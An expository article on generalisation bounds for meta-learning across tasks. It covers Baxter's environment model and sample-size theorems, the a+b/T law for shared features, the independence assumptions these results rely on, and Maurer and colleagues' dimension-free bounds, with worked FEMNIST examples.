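# Generalisation bounds for meta-learning across tasks, and the independence assumptions behind them

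## What a generalisation bound across tasks promises

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm uses data from many related problems to make a new problem of the same kind easier to solve. Ordinary supervised learning treats each problem separately, and a human expert chooses the form of the predictor beforehand. In meta-learning, that form is partly learned from the earlier problems. The algorithm often reuses a representation, a map that turns a raw input such as an image into a short list of useful features. With good features, a few labelled examples of the new problem may be enough to learn it.

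A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a predictor can do on unseen data than on its training data. Meta-learning needs a more demanding kind of bound, because the unseen data come from an unseen problem. Most such theorems share a setting that extends the theory of learning a single problem and goes back to *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011), first published in 2000. The paper includes an early theorem on how many problems, and how many examples of each, are enough.

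### One task

A task is a probability distribution $P$ over labelled examples $(x,y)$, together with a loss function $\ell$ that scores a prediction against the true label. Handwriting recognition is a convenient example. Take one writer, and the question whether a character she has written is a 1 or a 7. Here $P$ generates images of her 1s and 7s with the correct labels, and the loss is 1 for a misreading and 0 otherwise. The risk of a predictor $f$ is its expected loss on a fresh example:

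$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

We can't compute this number because we don't know $P$, so we estimate it with the empirical risk $\hat R_S(f)$, the average loss over a sample $S$ of $n$ examples. The usual assumption connecting the two is that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each comes from the same $P$ and no draw affects another.

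For losses between 0 and 1, Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 that any single predictor, fixed before anyone looks at the sample, satisfies

$$\Pr\big(|R_P(f)-\hat R_S(f)|>s\big)\le 2e^{-2ns^2}.$$

Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, derives the one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality. For any positive $t$, the probability that the gap $R_P(f)-\hat R_S(f)$ exceeds $s$ is at most the expected value of $e^{tn(R_P(f)-\hat R_S(f))}$ divided by $e^{tns}$. Since the examples are independent, the expectation factors into $n$ terms, one per example, each at most $e^{t^2/8}$. Setting $t=4s$ minimises the resulting bound, giving $e^{-2ns^2}$. The factor of 2 in the inequality above accounts for gaps in either direction.

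If we set the right-hand side to a failure probability $\delta$ and solve for $s$, the gap is at most $\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 100 examples and $\delta=0.05$, this bound is $\sqrt{3.69/200}$, or about 0.14. So if a predictor misclassifies 10 of 100 characters, its true error rate is below about 24%, at 95% confidence. With 400 examples, the bound on the gap would be half as large.

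The condition that the predictor was fixed in advance matters because a learning algorithm picks its predictor for doing well on the sample, so that predictor's empirical risk tends to underestimate its true risk. If the algorithm chooses among $M$ candidates, the chance that at least one has a misleading empirical risk is at most $M$ times the chance for one. The bound on the gap then grows to $\sqrt{\ln(2M/\delta)/(2n)}$, which for 100 examples is 0.23 with a thousand candidates and 0.30 with a million. Alquier attributes the extra $\ln M$ to the need to learn which candidate is best.

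Most interesting classes of predictors are infinite, so their bounds replace $\ln M$ with another measure of complexity. The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. The Rademacher average measures how closely the best-matching function in the class fits random plus and minus signs on the sample points. The Gaussian average uses normally distributed numbers instead of signs.

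For a class of VC dimension $v$, a sample of order $(v+\ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$ brings the gap down to $\varepsilon$ for all predictors in the class at once. A representation can reduce the sample size needed by lowering $v$. A linear classifier with a free threshold on $d$ inputs has VC dimension $d+1$, which is 785 for an image of 28 by 28 pixels. If an earlier map has already reduced the image to 20 features, the VC dimension is 21, and the number of examples in this formula falls by a factor of more than thirty.

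The constants in such theorems can be very large. In the classical VC bound as Baxter states it, a class of VC dimension 10 needs roughly 400,000 examples to guarantee a gap of at most 0.1 at $\delta=0.05$. Bounds of this type are good evidence of how error scales with the quantities in them, but they predict the error itself poorly.

### Many tasks

*LEAF* (2018), a benchmark for federated learning (training across many devices, each with its own data), includes FEMNIST, a set of handwritten digits and letters divided by writer. It has 805,263 characters from 3,550 writers, about 227 per writer on average. Each writer is a task. Sometimes no single classifier can suit every task, because one person's 1, with a long upstroke, may be nearly the same image as another person's 7. But strokes, corners and loops are useful for reading anyone's handwriting.

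The standard way to model this combination, used in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning* (Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes, 2015), is to split each predictor into two parts. A representation $h$, shared by all tasks, maps the $d$ input dimensions to $k$ features. A head $g$, specific to one task, maps those features to a prediction. The full predictor is $g\circ h$. Training consists of jointly choosing one $h$ from a class $\mathcal H$ and $T$ heads from a class $\mathcal G$ to minimise the average loss over all the training data.

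A promise about a new writer requires some link between her and the old ones. Baxter supplied it with what he called an environment, and what later authors often call a meta-distribution: an unknown probability distribution $Q$ whose draws are themselves tasks. For handwriting, a draw from $Q$ is a person. The data arise in two stages:

1. Draw $T$ tasks $P_1,\dots,P_T$ from $Q$.
2. Draw $n$ examples from each $P_t$, which gives $T$ samples $S_1,\dots,S_T$.

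Later, a new task $P$ is also drawn from $Q$, with a sample of $m$ examples. Several papers set $m = n$, but the two need not be equal. In practice, writers supply different numbers of characters, and Baxter used the same $n$ for every task mainly to simplify the analysis.

This description contains two independence assumptions. Task-level independence means that the tasks are i.i.d. draws from $Q$. Within-task independence means that, once the task is fixed, its examples are i.i.d. draws from it. Both assumptions are still in use. For example, *Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization* (Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui, 2026) proves a new kind of result, in which the error on a new task falls faster with $m$ when $n$ was larger in training, but it assumes i.i.d. tasks, i.i.d. examples within each task, a shared feature extractor and a head.

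### Three quantities that share a name

Papers on this subject use "error", "risk" and "generalisation" for at least three different things, and a theorem about one can be of little use to a reader who needs another.

The easiest to reach is the average risk on the training tasks themselves:

$$R_{\mathrm{avg}}(h,g_1,\dots,g_T)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}R_{P_t}(g_t\circ h).$$

Multi-task learning aims to make this small. The guarantee covers new examples from the same writers, and it needs no meta-distribution because the $T$ tasks can be any $T$ distributions. *Robust Multi-Task Learning for Principal Component Analysis* (2026) has an experiment of this type, though its goal is to find the directions along which each writer's images vary most, rather than to classify them. It takes a fixed set of 25 FEMNIST writers and tests on a held-out 20% of each writer's images. Some methods that pooled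 the writers without adapting to their differences suffered from negative transfer, meaning that the sharing made results worse.

Meta-learning is about writers outside the training set. Let $\hat g_{h,S}$ be the head that minimises the empirical risk of $g\circ h$ on a sample $S$. The transfer risk of a representation is the expected loss on a new task after fitting a head to $m$ examples of it:

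$$R_{Q,m}(h)=\mathbb{E}_{P\sim Q}\;\mathbb{E}_{S\sim P^m}\big[R_P(\hat g_{h,S}\circ h)\big].$$

The formula describes an experiment in which we draw a writer, collect $m$ of her characters, fit a head, and measure the error on her other characters. *On Data Efficiency of Meta-learning* (Al-Shedivat, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the same definition for any procedure that turns a sample into a predictor. This wider form covers systems such as *MetaHTR* (Sain and Song, 2021), which adapts a text recogniser to a new writer's handwriting with a single gradient step and gains 5 to 7% on average from fewer than 16 samples. *MetaWriter* (2025) addresses a harder problem, adapting to a new writer from a few unlabelled images, whereas most of the theory assumes that the $m$ examples have labels.

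The remaining quantity leaves the sample from the new task out altogether and gives each task the best head in the class:

$$R^*_Q(h)=\mathbb{E}_{P\sim Q}\Big[\min_{g\in\mathcal G}R_P(g\circ h)\Big].$$

$R^*_Q(h)$ measures the representation alone. Baxter bounds a version of it, and so do Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues (2023) in *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task*. Since no fitted head can beat the best one, $R^*_Q(h)\le R_{Q,m}(h)$ for every $h$ and $m$. The difference can be large, because a representation may allow an excellent head for every writer while five characters are far too few to find it. Aliakbarpour and colleagues put the additional requirement at roughly $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal G)/\varepsilon^2$ examples of the new task, up to logarithmic factors, for an expected error within $2\varepsilon$ of the best-head value. That number can be much larger or much smaller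 than $n$, so a theorem in which only $T$ and $n$ appear may not state how many examples the new task needs.

The excess risk compares the transfer risk of the learned representation $\hat h$ with the best that the two classes allow:

$$R_{Q,m}(\hat h)-\min_{h\in\mathcal H}R^*_Q(h).$$

Maurer and colleagues use this benchmark with $m=n$. It is strict because it assumes full knowledge of $Q$ and of each new task. It also depends on the classes, so if no representation in $\mathcal H$ suits the writers, the excess risk can be near zero even when the reading is terrible. Theorists call the problem realisable when the benchmark is exactly zero, and agnostic when this is not assumed. Bounds are usually much better in the realisable case.

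Transfer risk and best-head risk are both averages over new tasks, so the error on a particular task can be higher. Baxter points out that Markov's inequality limits how often it is much higher. If the best-head risk is 0.05, at most a quarter of new writers can have a best-head error of 0.2 or more. A guarantee for every task in the family requires a further assumption. Fukuchi and colleagues, who choose the representation by its error on the worst training task instead of the average error, have to assume that random draws from $Q$ come close, with reasonable probability, to every task that could arise.

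The data an experiment holds back determine whether it measures multi-task learning or meta-learning. *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?* (2021) uses the handwriting data for both purposes, holding back some characters from the writers used in training and excluding another 20% of writers from training entirely. Only results on the excluded writers give evidence about transfer risk.

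The two goals are nevertheless close in theory. Aliakbarpour and colleagues show how to turn a multi-task learner into a meta-learner. The meta-learner stores the $T$ training samples. When a new writer arrives with $n$ examples, it puts her sample at a random position among the others, runs the multi-task learner on all $T+1$ samples, and returns the predictor for her position. Her task is drawn i.i.d. from $Q$ like the others, so her expected error equals the expected average error over the $T+1$ tasks. However, the method produces no reusable representation, and every new writer requires another run over all the stored samples.

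### Where the error comes from

A meta-learning algorithm sees only its training loss, the average over tasks of the loss that the best-fitting head achieves on its own sample:

$$\hat L(h)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min_{g\in\mathcal G}\hat R_{S_t}(g\circ h).$$

How far this lies from the transfer risk depends on both $T$ and $n$, and one intermediate quantity separates the two influences. Let $L_n(h)$ be the expected training loss on a fresh task with $n$ examples, that is, the value to which $\hat L(h)$ would settle for a fixed $h$ if the supply of tasks were endless. With $m=n$,

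$$R_{Q,n}(h)-\hat L(h)=\underbrace{R_{Q,n}(h)-L_n(h)}_{\text{finitely many examples per task}}+\underbrace{L_n(h)-\hat L(h)}_{\text{finitely many tasks}}.$$

This decomposition only requires adding and subtracting $L_n(h)$. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning and Applications* (Jose and Simeone, 2020) bases its proofs on this split and calls the two parts within-task and environment-level uncertainty.

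The within-task part exists because the same characters are used to choose the head and to grade it. It is never negative, because a head's loss on the sample that selected it is, on average, no higher than the best head's true risk, so $L_n(h)\le R^*_Q(h)\le R_{Q,n}(h)$. With very small samples, the within-task part can account for the entire risk. A linear head with a threshold on $k$ features can fit any $k+1$ labelled points perfectly unless they are in degenerate positions, so with $n=k+1$ the training loss is zero for good and bad representations alike.

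Jose and Simeone show that the within-task part vanishes from the average gap if we fit each head on $m$ of a writer's characters and score it on the remaining $n-m$. For a fixed $h$, the expected score is then exactly the transfer risk $R_{Q,m}(h)$. However, this split leaves fewer examples for fitting.

Holding back characters does not increase the number of writers. Under the two-stage sampling, each writer contributes one score between 0 and 1, and these $T$ scores are i.i.d., so Hoeffding's inequality applies with $T$ in place of $n$. For one fixed representation and $\delta=0.05$, the gap is guaranteed to be at most 0.27 with 25 writers, 0.14 with 100, and 0.023 with all 3,550. The 805,263 characters are not i.i.d. draws from a single distribution, because characters by the same person come from the same draw of $Q$. If they were, the same inequality would give 0.0015, about a fifteenth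 of the bound for 3,550 writers.

The benefit of extra examples from old writers depends on how much the writers differ, and Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case. Maurer and colleagues describe that case with an environment in which every task consists of a single example, repeated forever. One draw then fully determines the task, so $n$ is irrelevant and the problem is the same as learning one ordinary task from $T$ examples. At the opposite extreme, every draw from $Q$ is the same task, so all $nT$ examples are i.i.d. and only their total number matters.

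When an algorithm selects its representation from a class $\mathcal H$, the bound includes a term for the complexity of $\mathcal H$, as in the single-task case, but here that term shrinks as the number of tasks grows. These bounds typically have one term of order $1/\sqrt T$, which depends on the complexity of the representations, and another of order $1/\sqrt n$, which depends on the complexity of the heads. More characters from the same writers reduce only the second term.

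## 1995 to 2000: the first bounds on tasks and examples

Jonathan Baxter proved the first bounds for this setting in 1995. He published them in *Learning Internal Representations* (Baxter, 1995) and *Learning Model Bias* (Baxter, 2019), a 1995 conference paper whose online copy is dated 2019. His 2000 paper contains the most complete version of the theory.

Baxter wanted an algorithm to learn its own bias, meaning whatever makes it favour some predictors over others before it sees any data. An expert normally supplies this bias by choosing a hypothesis space, the set of predictors the algorithm can choose from. A very large space takes many examples to search reliably, and a small one may not contain a good predictor.

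### Choosing a space instead of a predictor

In Baxter's model, the algorithm receives a family $\mathbb F$ of hypothesis spaces and must pick one space $F$ that suits the whole environment. With a shared representation and separate heads, each representation $h$ defines the space of all predictors $g\circ h$, so picking a space amounts to picking a representation. The theory also covers other families, such as one in which some spaces contain only smooth functions and others contain more irregular ones.

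The best space is the one with the lowest best-head risk $R^*_Q(F)$, where the minimum now runs over all predictors in $F$. The algorithm does not know $Q$, so it minimises the training loss $\hat L(F)$, which is the lowest empirical risk in $F$ on each sample, averaged over the $T$ samples.

Baxter notes that this average is a biased estimate of $R^*_Q(F)$. An unbiased estimate would average the lowest true risk on each training task, which the algorithm cannot compute.

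Suppose that each writer's 1s look the same as their 7s, so that the labels behave like tosses of a fair coin, and that $F$ contains only two predictors, "always 1" and "always 7". Both have a true risk of 0.5 on every task. In a sample of five characters, however, the better predictor errs only on the less frequent label, so its expected empirical error is about 0.31. Data from a million such writers would give a very precise estimate of 0.31 but come no closer to 0.5. Only more characters per writer reduce the gap, which is roughly $0.4/\sqrt n$ for $n$ characters, or just under 0.1 with 16 characters and 0.04 with 100.

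### The theorem of 2000

The number of tasks and examples needed depends on how rich the family is. Most families are infinite, so Baxter measures their richness with covering numbers. The covering number of a set at scale $\varepsilon$ is the smallest number of points such that every member of the set lies within $\varepsilon$ of one of them. He uses two covering numbers, which he calls capacities.

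The task-level capacity $C_{\text{task}}(\varepsilon)$ measures the size of a family of hypothesis spaces. For each task, a space has a lowest risk that its predictors can achieve. Two spaces are close if these lowest risks differ little on average over tasks drawn from $Q$, even if the spaces contain very different predictors. The capacity is the family's largest $\varepsilon$-covering number under this distance, over all choices of $Q$.

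The example-level capacity $C_{\text{ex}}(\varepsilon,T)$ counts lists of $T$ predictors, one per task, where all the predictors in a list come from the same space. Two lists are close if their average losses on one example from each task differ little in expectation. The capacity is the covering number for the sequence of $T$ tasks that makes it largest.

Baxter's Theorem 2 holds for any meta-distribution $Q$ and any loss between 0 and 1, under a weak technical condition on the family. Suppose the number of tasks satisfies

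$$T\ge\max\left\{\frac{256}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{8\,C_{\text{task}}(\varepsilon/32)}{\delta},\ \frac{64}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}$$

and the number of examples of each task satisfies

$$n\ge\max\left\{\frac{256}{T\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{8\,C_{\text{ex}}(\varepsilon/32,\,T)}{\delta},\ \frac{64}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}.$$

Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every space $F$ in the family satisfies $R^*_Q(F)\le\hat L(F)+\varepsilon$.

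The inequality covers all spaces at once, so it holds however the algorithm searches. Gradient descent may not find the lowest empirical error on each sample, but the error it reaches is an upper bound on $\hat L(F)$, so adding $\varepsilon$ to it still gives an upper bound on $R^*_Q(F)$. The theorem is no help if $\hat L(F)$ is large for every space in the family. Someone still has to choose the family, though it is usually easier to guess that some good set of features exists than to guess the features.

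Neither condition mentions the new task's sample size $m$, which Baxter covers in a companion theorem. If

$$m\ge\max\left\{\frac{64}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{4\,C(\varepsilon/16,F)}{\delta},\ \frac{16}{\varepsilon^2}\right\},$$

then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true and empirical risks on the new task satisfy $R_P(f)\le\hat R_S(f)+\varepsilon$ for every $f$ in $F$. Here $C(\varepsilon,F)$ is the capacity of the chosen space alone. An algorithm that had learned nothing from earlier tasks would have to consider the predictors in all the spaces together, and that union usually has a far larger capacity.

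### How the proof works

Baxter places a third quantity between $\hat L(F)$ and $R^*_Q(F)$, namely the average over the training tasks of the lowest true risk in $F$:

$$\bar R_T(F)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\min_{f\in F}R_{P_t}(f).$$

The gap between $\hat L$ and $\bar R_T$ comes from having finitely many examples, and the gap between $\bar R_T$ and $R^*_Q$ from having finitely many tasks. Baxter shows that each gap is at most half the tolerance with probability at least $1-\delta/2$.

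The argument for the examples has four steps:

1. If $\hat L(F)$ and $\bar R_T(F)$ are far apart for some space, then some list of $T$ predictors from that space has an average empirical loss far from its average true loss. It is therefore enough to control the lists.
2. Imagine a second sample of the same size from the same tasks. If a list's loss on the first sample is far from the truth, its losses on the two samples probably differ as well, because the second sample is probably typical. This step is the source of the minimum of $64/\varepsilon^2$ examples.
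3. For each example, toss a fair coin to decide whether it changes places with its counterpart in the second sample. Both come from the same task, so the exchange leaves all probabilities as they were. For any one list, a large difference between the two samples would now need many of the $nT$ coin tosses to favour the same side, and Hoeffding's inequality makes the chance of that exponentially small in $nT$.
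4. Replace the infinitely many lists by a finite set of reference lists, and multiply the probability from step 3 by their number.

The product $nT$ in the exponent explains why $T$ appears in the denominator of the condition on $n$.

Baxter applies the same result to the tasks, treating each training task as a single example drawn from $Q$ and each space's profile as a predictor's loss. This gives only $T$ independent draws, so the condition on $T$ does not involve $n$. The exchanges in step 3 require independent examples within each task, and the corresponding exchanges at the task level require independent tasks.

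### What the constants mean in practice

With $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\delta=0.05$ and a task-level capacity of one million, the logarithm is $\ln(8{,}000{,}000/0.05)\approx 18.9$ and the factor in front is 25,600, so the theorem requires about 484,000 tasks. It also requires at least 6,400 examples per task, however many tasks there are, and more if the example-level capacity is large. In total, that is over three billion labelled examples. With FEMNIST's 3,550 writers as the tasks and the same capacity, the smallest $\varepsilon$ the theorem can guarantee is 1.17, which is uninformative because the loss never exceeds 1.

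Most of the 484,000 tasks come from the method of proof. The proof halves the tolerance once to share it between examples and tasks, once to bring in the second sample, and once to move from a list to its reference list. Each halving quadruples the sample size, so the three together multiply it by 64. If the family consisted of exactly a million spaces, the proof would not need reference points or a second sample at the task level. Hoeffding's inequality, applied to each space with the same half-share of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, would control the task-level gap with about 3,600 tasks.

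*Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn* (Baxter, 2020), an earlier book chapter despite the date of its online copy, states a variant with different constants. In the same example, it requires about 544,000 tasks but a minimum of only 1,800 examples per task. Baxter notes there that he had not tried hard to optimise the numbers. If some space fits all the training samples perfectly, $1/\varepsilon^2$ improves to $1/\varepsilon$, and the requirements fall to about 24,000 tasks with a minimum of 320 examples each.

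The theorem shows how the data requirements grow but, like the VC bound, is not a guide to how much data to collect. The required number of tasks depends on the logarithm of the capacity, so raising the capacity from a million to a trillion increases the number of tasks from 484,000 to about 837,000. Halving $\varepsilon$ at a fixed capacity quadruples it.

### Features and the a + b/T law

Baxter's best-known result comes from working out the capacities for shared features. He considers a neural network with $W$ weights that maps $d$ inputs to $k$ features. Each task has its own head, a linear function of the features with $k+1$ weights, followed by a squashing function that keeps the output between 0 and 1. All the weights are bounded, and the loss is the squared error.

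A list of $T$ predictors then involves $T$ separate choices of head but only one choice of features. Its capacity is at most the capacity of the heads raised to the power $T$, times the capacity of the features. The condition on $n$ takes the logarithm and divides by $T$. The heads therefore contribute a fixed amount, while the contribution of the features shrinks as $1/T$. For fixed $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ the result is

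$$n=O\!\left(a+\frac bT\right),\qquad T=O(b),\qquad a=k+1,\quad b=W.$$

In *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Bias Learning* (2019), first published in 1996, $a$ more generally measures the dimension of the smallest hypothesis space that can learn every task in the environment, and $b$ measures the dimension of the space of possible preprocessings.

The table below applies the law to 20 features, so $a=21$, and a feature network with 10,000 weights. It leaves out the constants and the factors in $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, so only the ratios between its numbers are meaningful.

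| Training tasks $T$ | Examples per task, $a+b/T$ | Examples in total, $aT+b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,021 | 10,021 |
| 10 | 1,021 | 10,210 |
| 100 | 121 | 12,100 |
| 1,000 | 31 | 31,000 |
| 10,000 | 22 | 220,000 |

The total number of examples needed equals the number of weights in the whole network, including the heads, which is about what ordinary learning theory would predict. Learning a hundred tasks together takes only about a fifth more data than learning one task alone.

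Baxter estimates that learning the tasks together reduces the examples needed per task by a factor of about $(a+b)/(a+b/T)$, which he calls the gain. The gain is close to $T$ when the features contain nearly all the weights, and close to 1 when the heads do, because the tasks are then practically separate problems. Once the features are known, a new task needs of the order of $a$ examples instead of $a+b$, or 21 instead of 10,021 in the units of the table.

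These upper bounds alone cannot prove that sharing helps, since learning each task separately might also need less data than its bound suggests. Baxter therefore looked for a lower bound and found one for Boolean features, where every unit in the network outputs $+1$ or $-1$. It uses a version of the VC dimension for $T$ tasks, defined as the largest $n$ for which there are $T$ lists of $n$ inputs that the family can label in every possible way, using one space for all the lists. Up to constants and a factor of $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, this dimension divided by $\varepsilon^2$ is the number of examples per task that is both sufficient and necessary for learning $T$ tasks.

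The lower bound contains a term in $W/T$ because the family as a whole can label about $W/2$ inputs in every way. Baxter divides these inputs among the tasks, so each task receives about $W/(2T)$ of them, and the labels of one task's inputs give no information about those of another. Baxter then makes each label a toss of a slightly biased coin, so an algorithm must see each input on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ times to find out which label is more common. The result confirms the $a+b/T$ law up to logarithmic factors. It applies only to the average error on the training tasks, so it supports the law for multi-task learning but leaves open how many tasks are necessary for a guarantee on new ones.

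Baxter also derived the law from a Bayesian model, which he presented most fully in *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Learning to Learn via Multiple Task Sampling* (Baxter, 1997). Here $a+b$ numbers describe each task, and $b$ of them are the same throughout the environment. The algorithm starts from a probability distribution over the possible environments and updates it by Bayes' rule as examples of all $T$ tasks arrive. Its loss is the extra information per task that it needs to encode the next example, compared with someone who knows the tasks exactly. As Baxter reports in the chapter, the loss accumulated over $n$ examples of each task is

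$$\frac{\ln n}{2}\left(a+\frac bT\right)+o(\ln n),$$

and if the $b$ shared numbers are known from the start, the term $b/T$ disappears. The formula has a simple interpretation. With $n$ examples, an algorithm can determine a number to a precision of about $1/\sqrt n$, which takes about $\tfrac12\ln n$ units of information, and the $T$ tasks split the cost of the shared numbers equally.

This is an equality to leading order, so the $a+b/T$ form here cannot result from a loose bound. But the model requires the true environment to be among those the algorithm allows for, and the formula holds only in the limit of large $n$ with $T$ fixed.

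### How many tasks are really necessary?

The condition $T=O(b)$ is the weak point of the theory. If the feature network has several hundred thousand weights, the condition requires at least that many tasks, before counting constant factors. Baxter described this bound as very large in 1995 and expected fewer tasks to be enough in practice.

Baxter's first experiment used a small environment. The inputs were the 385 ten-bit strings that contain between one and four 1s, and each task was one of the 14 non-constant functions that depend only on the number of 1s. A network trained on a single task with 131 examples learned that task perfectly, but its features did not distinguish strings with two, three and four 1s, because the task did not require it. With 5 tasks and 31 examples of each, the features separated the four groups, though each group was still spread out. With 13 tasks and 31 examples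 of each, the separation was perfect. The error of the representation fell steadily as the number of tasks grew. However, Baxter drew the tasks with replacement from only 14 functions, so 13 draws cover about nine of them on average, which left few functions that were new to the network.

In 1997, Baxter and Bartlett reported a harder test in *The Canonical Distortion Measure in Feature Space and 1-NN Classification*, using 90,918 scanned images of 3,018 printed Japanese characters, some clean and some badly degraded. Each task was to tell one character from all the others. They trained a network with a shared layer of features on 400 of these tasks, using 90% of the images, and the resulting classifiers had an average error of 2.85% on the other 10%.

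They then used the features to measure the distance between images. Two images are far apart by this measure if a randomly drawn task is likely to label them differently. When every task is a linear function of the same features, this distance is the squared Euclidean distance between feature vectors after a linear change of coordinates, which Baxter and Bartlett estimated from the 400 heads. They gave each test image the label of the nearest training image.

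The error was 2.2% when the other 2,618 characters were grouped into a single class. When the system distinguished all 3,018 characters, the error was 7.5%, compared with 4.8% for a system with hand-picked features and a specially designed matching routine. Baxter later cited this result as evidence that the bound on the number of tasks may be very weak, since features with several hundred thousand weights had transferred from 400 characters to some 2,600 others. Even with 100,000 weights, Theorem 2 would require tens of billions of tasks if the unspecified constant inside the logarithm of the capacity is set to 1.

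The comparison is imperfect because the training data included images of the 2,618 characters as negative examples, although the network was never trained to distinguish them from one another. The nearest-neighbour step also used about 27 labelled images of every character, and the 7.5% error rate covers all 3,018 characters, including the 400 from training.

Learning a metric may also require fewer tasks than learning a hypothesis space. Baxter and Bartlett prove a separate bound for the metric, in which the number of tasks required does not depend on the complexity of the functions that represent the metric. For tasks with labels 0 and 1, about 14,000 tasks are enough to estimate the expected squared error of a learned metric to within 0.1 at $\delta=0.05$. Their explanation is that a distance between inputs is much less to learn than a space of predictors.

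For features in general, Baxter could not prove that a number of tasks proportional to $W$ is necessary. He suspected that the looseness came from his bound on the task-level capacity, because that bound is the same whether the heads are simple or complex. Maurer and colleagues later replaced the covering numbers with Gaussian averages, which can stay small even when the number of weights is very large.

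## 2009 to 2016: learning shared features when the inputs have many dimensions

The number of tasks that Baxter's condition requires grows with the number of weights in the feature network, which grows with the input dimension. Computing just 20 linear features of a 28 by 28 image takes 15,680 weights. Between 2009 and 2016, Andreas Maurer, later working with Massimiliano Pontil and Bernardino Romera-Paredes, proved bounds in which the input dimension does not appear. These bounds hold even for inputs with infinitely many coordinates, which occur in kernel methods, where an algorithm works implicitly with a very long or infinite list of features.

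### Measuring capacity on the data

Baxter's covering numbers allow for the worst possible distribution. A Gaussian average depends only on the inputs that the algorithm has actually seen. On $n$ inputs, each function in a class produces a list of $n$ values, and the whole class produces a set $Y$ of such lists. The Gaussian average of the set is

$$G(Y)=\mathbb E\,\sup_{y\in Y}\sum_{i=1}^n\gamma_i y_i,$$

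where the $\gamma_i$ are independent standard normal numbers. The average is large for a class that can follow pure noise on these particular inputs.

Maurer (2014), in *A chain rule for the expected suprema of Gaussian processes*, states the standard theorem that connects this quantity to generalisation. For functions with values between 0 and 1 and $n$ i.i.d. points, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true mean of every function in the class exceeds its average on the sample by at most

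$$\frac{\sqrt{2\pi}}{n}\,G(Y)+\sqrt{\frac{9\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Linear functions illustrate why the bound need not depend on the input dimension. Consider all functions $x\mapsto\langle w,x\rangle$ whose weight vector $w$ has length at most $B$. The sum in the definition equals $\langle w,\sum_i\gamma_i x_i\rangle$, which is largest when $w$ has length $B$ and points along $\sum_i\gamma_i x_i$. Its expected maximum is therefore $B$ times the expected length of that random vector, and this product is at most $B\sqrt{\sum_i\|x_i\|^2}$. If the inputs have length at most 1, this is at most $B\sqrt n$, and dividing by $n$ gives a bound of $B/\sqrt n$.

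Covering numbers also add a logarithmic factor to the bounds. For a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the reference points must lie about $\varepsilon$ apart, and their number grows like a power of $1/\varepsilon$. Maurer and colleagues point out that this leads to excess risks of order $\sqrt{\ln T/T}$ and $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$, where Gaussian averages give $1/\sqrt T$ and $1/\sqrt n$. They concede that Baxter's families of hypothesis spaces are more general than shared representations, and that in the realisable case covering numbers easily give the much faster rates $\ln T/T$ and $\ln n/n$.

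### Linear features and sparse dictionaries

Maurer's *Transfer Bounds for Linear Feature Learning* (2009) considers regression tasks that are drawn from a meta-distribution and share a transformation of the inputs. Its bound estimates the expected error on a future task from the average training error on the observed tasks. The bound does not depend on the input dimension, and it holds for every transformation in a given class at once, so an algorithm can search the class for the one with the lowest training error. Maurer had already proved a margin-based multi-task bound in *Bounds for Linear Multi-Task Learning* (2006).

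The proof bounds the task-level and within-task parts of the error separately, as Maurer's later papers also do. *Incremental Learning-to-Learn with Statistical Guarantees* (2018) shows that an algorithm can have this kind of guarantee without holding all the tasks in memory. It analyses a method that updates linear features as tasks arrive and fits each head by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights). The bound is comparable to earlier ones for algorithms that process all the tasks together.

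In *Sparse coding for multitask and transfer learning* (2012, presented at a conference in 2013), Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes studied a representation with many features, of which each task needs only a few. The algorithm learns a dictionary of $k$ vectors, called atoms, each of length at most 1. Each task's weight vector is a combination of the atoms, and the absolute values of its $k$ coefficients must sum to at most $\alpha$, which favours combinations in which most coefficients are zero.

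Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1 and changes no faster than the prediction. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the excess of the average risk on the training tasks is at most

$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2S_1(k+12)}{nT}}+\alpha\sqrt{\frac{8S_\infty\ln(2k)}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(4/\delta)}{nT}},$$

and the excess transfer risk, with $n$ examples of the new task, is at most

$$\alpha k\sqrt{\frac{2\pi S_1}{T}}+4\alpha\sqrt{\frac{S_\infty(2+\ln k)}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(4/\delta)}{T}}.$$

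Here $S_1$ is the average squared length of the inputs. Each task's sample has a direction along which the average squared length of the inputs' projections is largest, and $S_\infty$ is that largest value averaged over tasks. The average is over the training tasks in the multi-task bound and over random tasks in the transfer bound. If the inputs spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions and $n$ is much smaller than $d$, then $S_1=1$ but $S_\infty\approx1/n$, so the term for fitting the coefficients shrinks like $\sqrt{\ln k}/n$.

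Because $k$ enters the term for the coefficients only through its logarithm, a large dictionary loosens the bound only slightly if there are enough tasks. For example, suppose two unrelated, equally large groups of tasks each have their own 20 atoms. Training on both groups together with 40 atoms, rather than on each separately with 20, leaves the ratio $k/T$ in the multi-task bound unchanged and increases the term for the coefficients by only 9%. The algorithm does not require information about which task belongs to which group.

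The transfer bound worsens more under the same merger, because its $k/\sqrt T$ term grows by a factor of $\sqrt2$. Maurer and colleagues suspected that this term was a product of their proof and conjectured that $\sqrt{k/T}$ could replace it.

The experiments support the role of sparsity. On synthetic tasks that each used two of 10 true atoms, the method still beat learning each task separately when it was given 40 atoms, but its performance dropped quickly with fewer than 10. When tasks used more than about 60% of the atoms, methods without this kind of sparsity did better.

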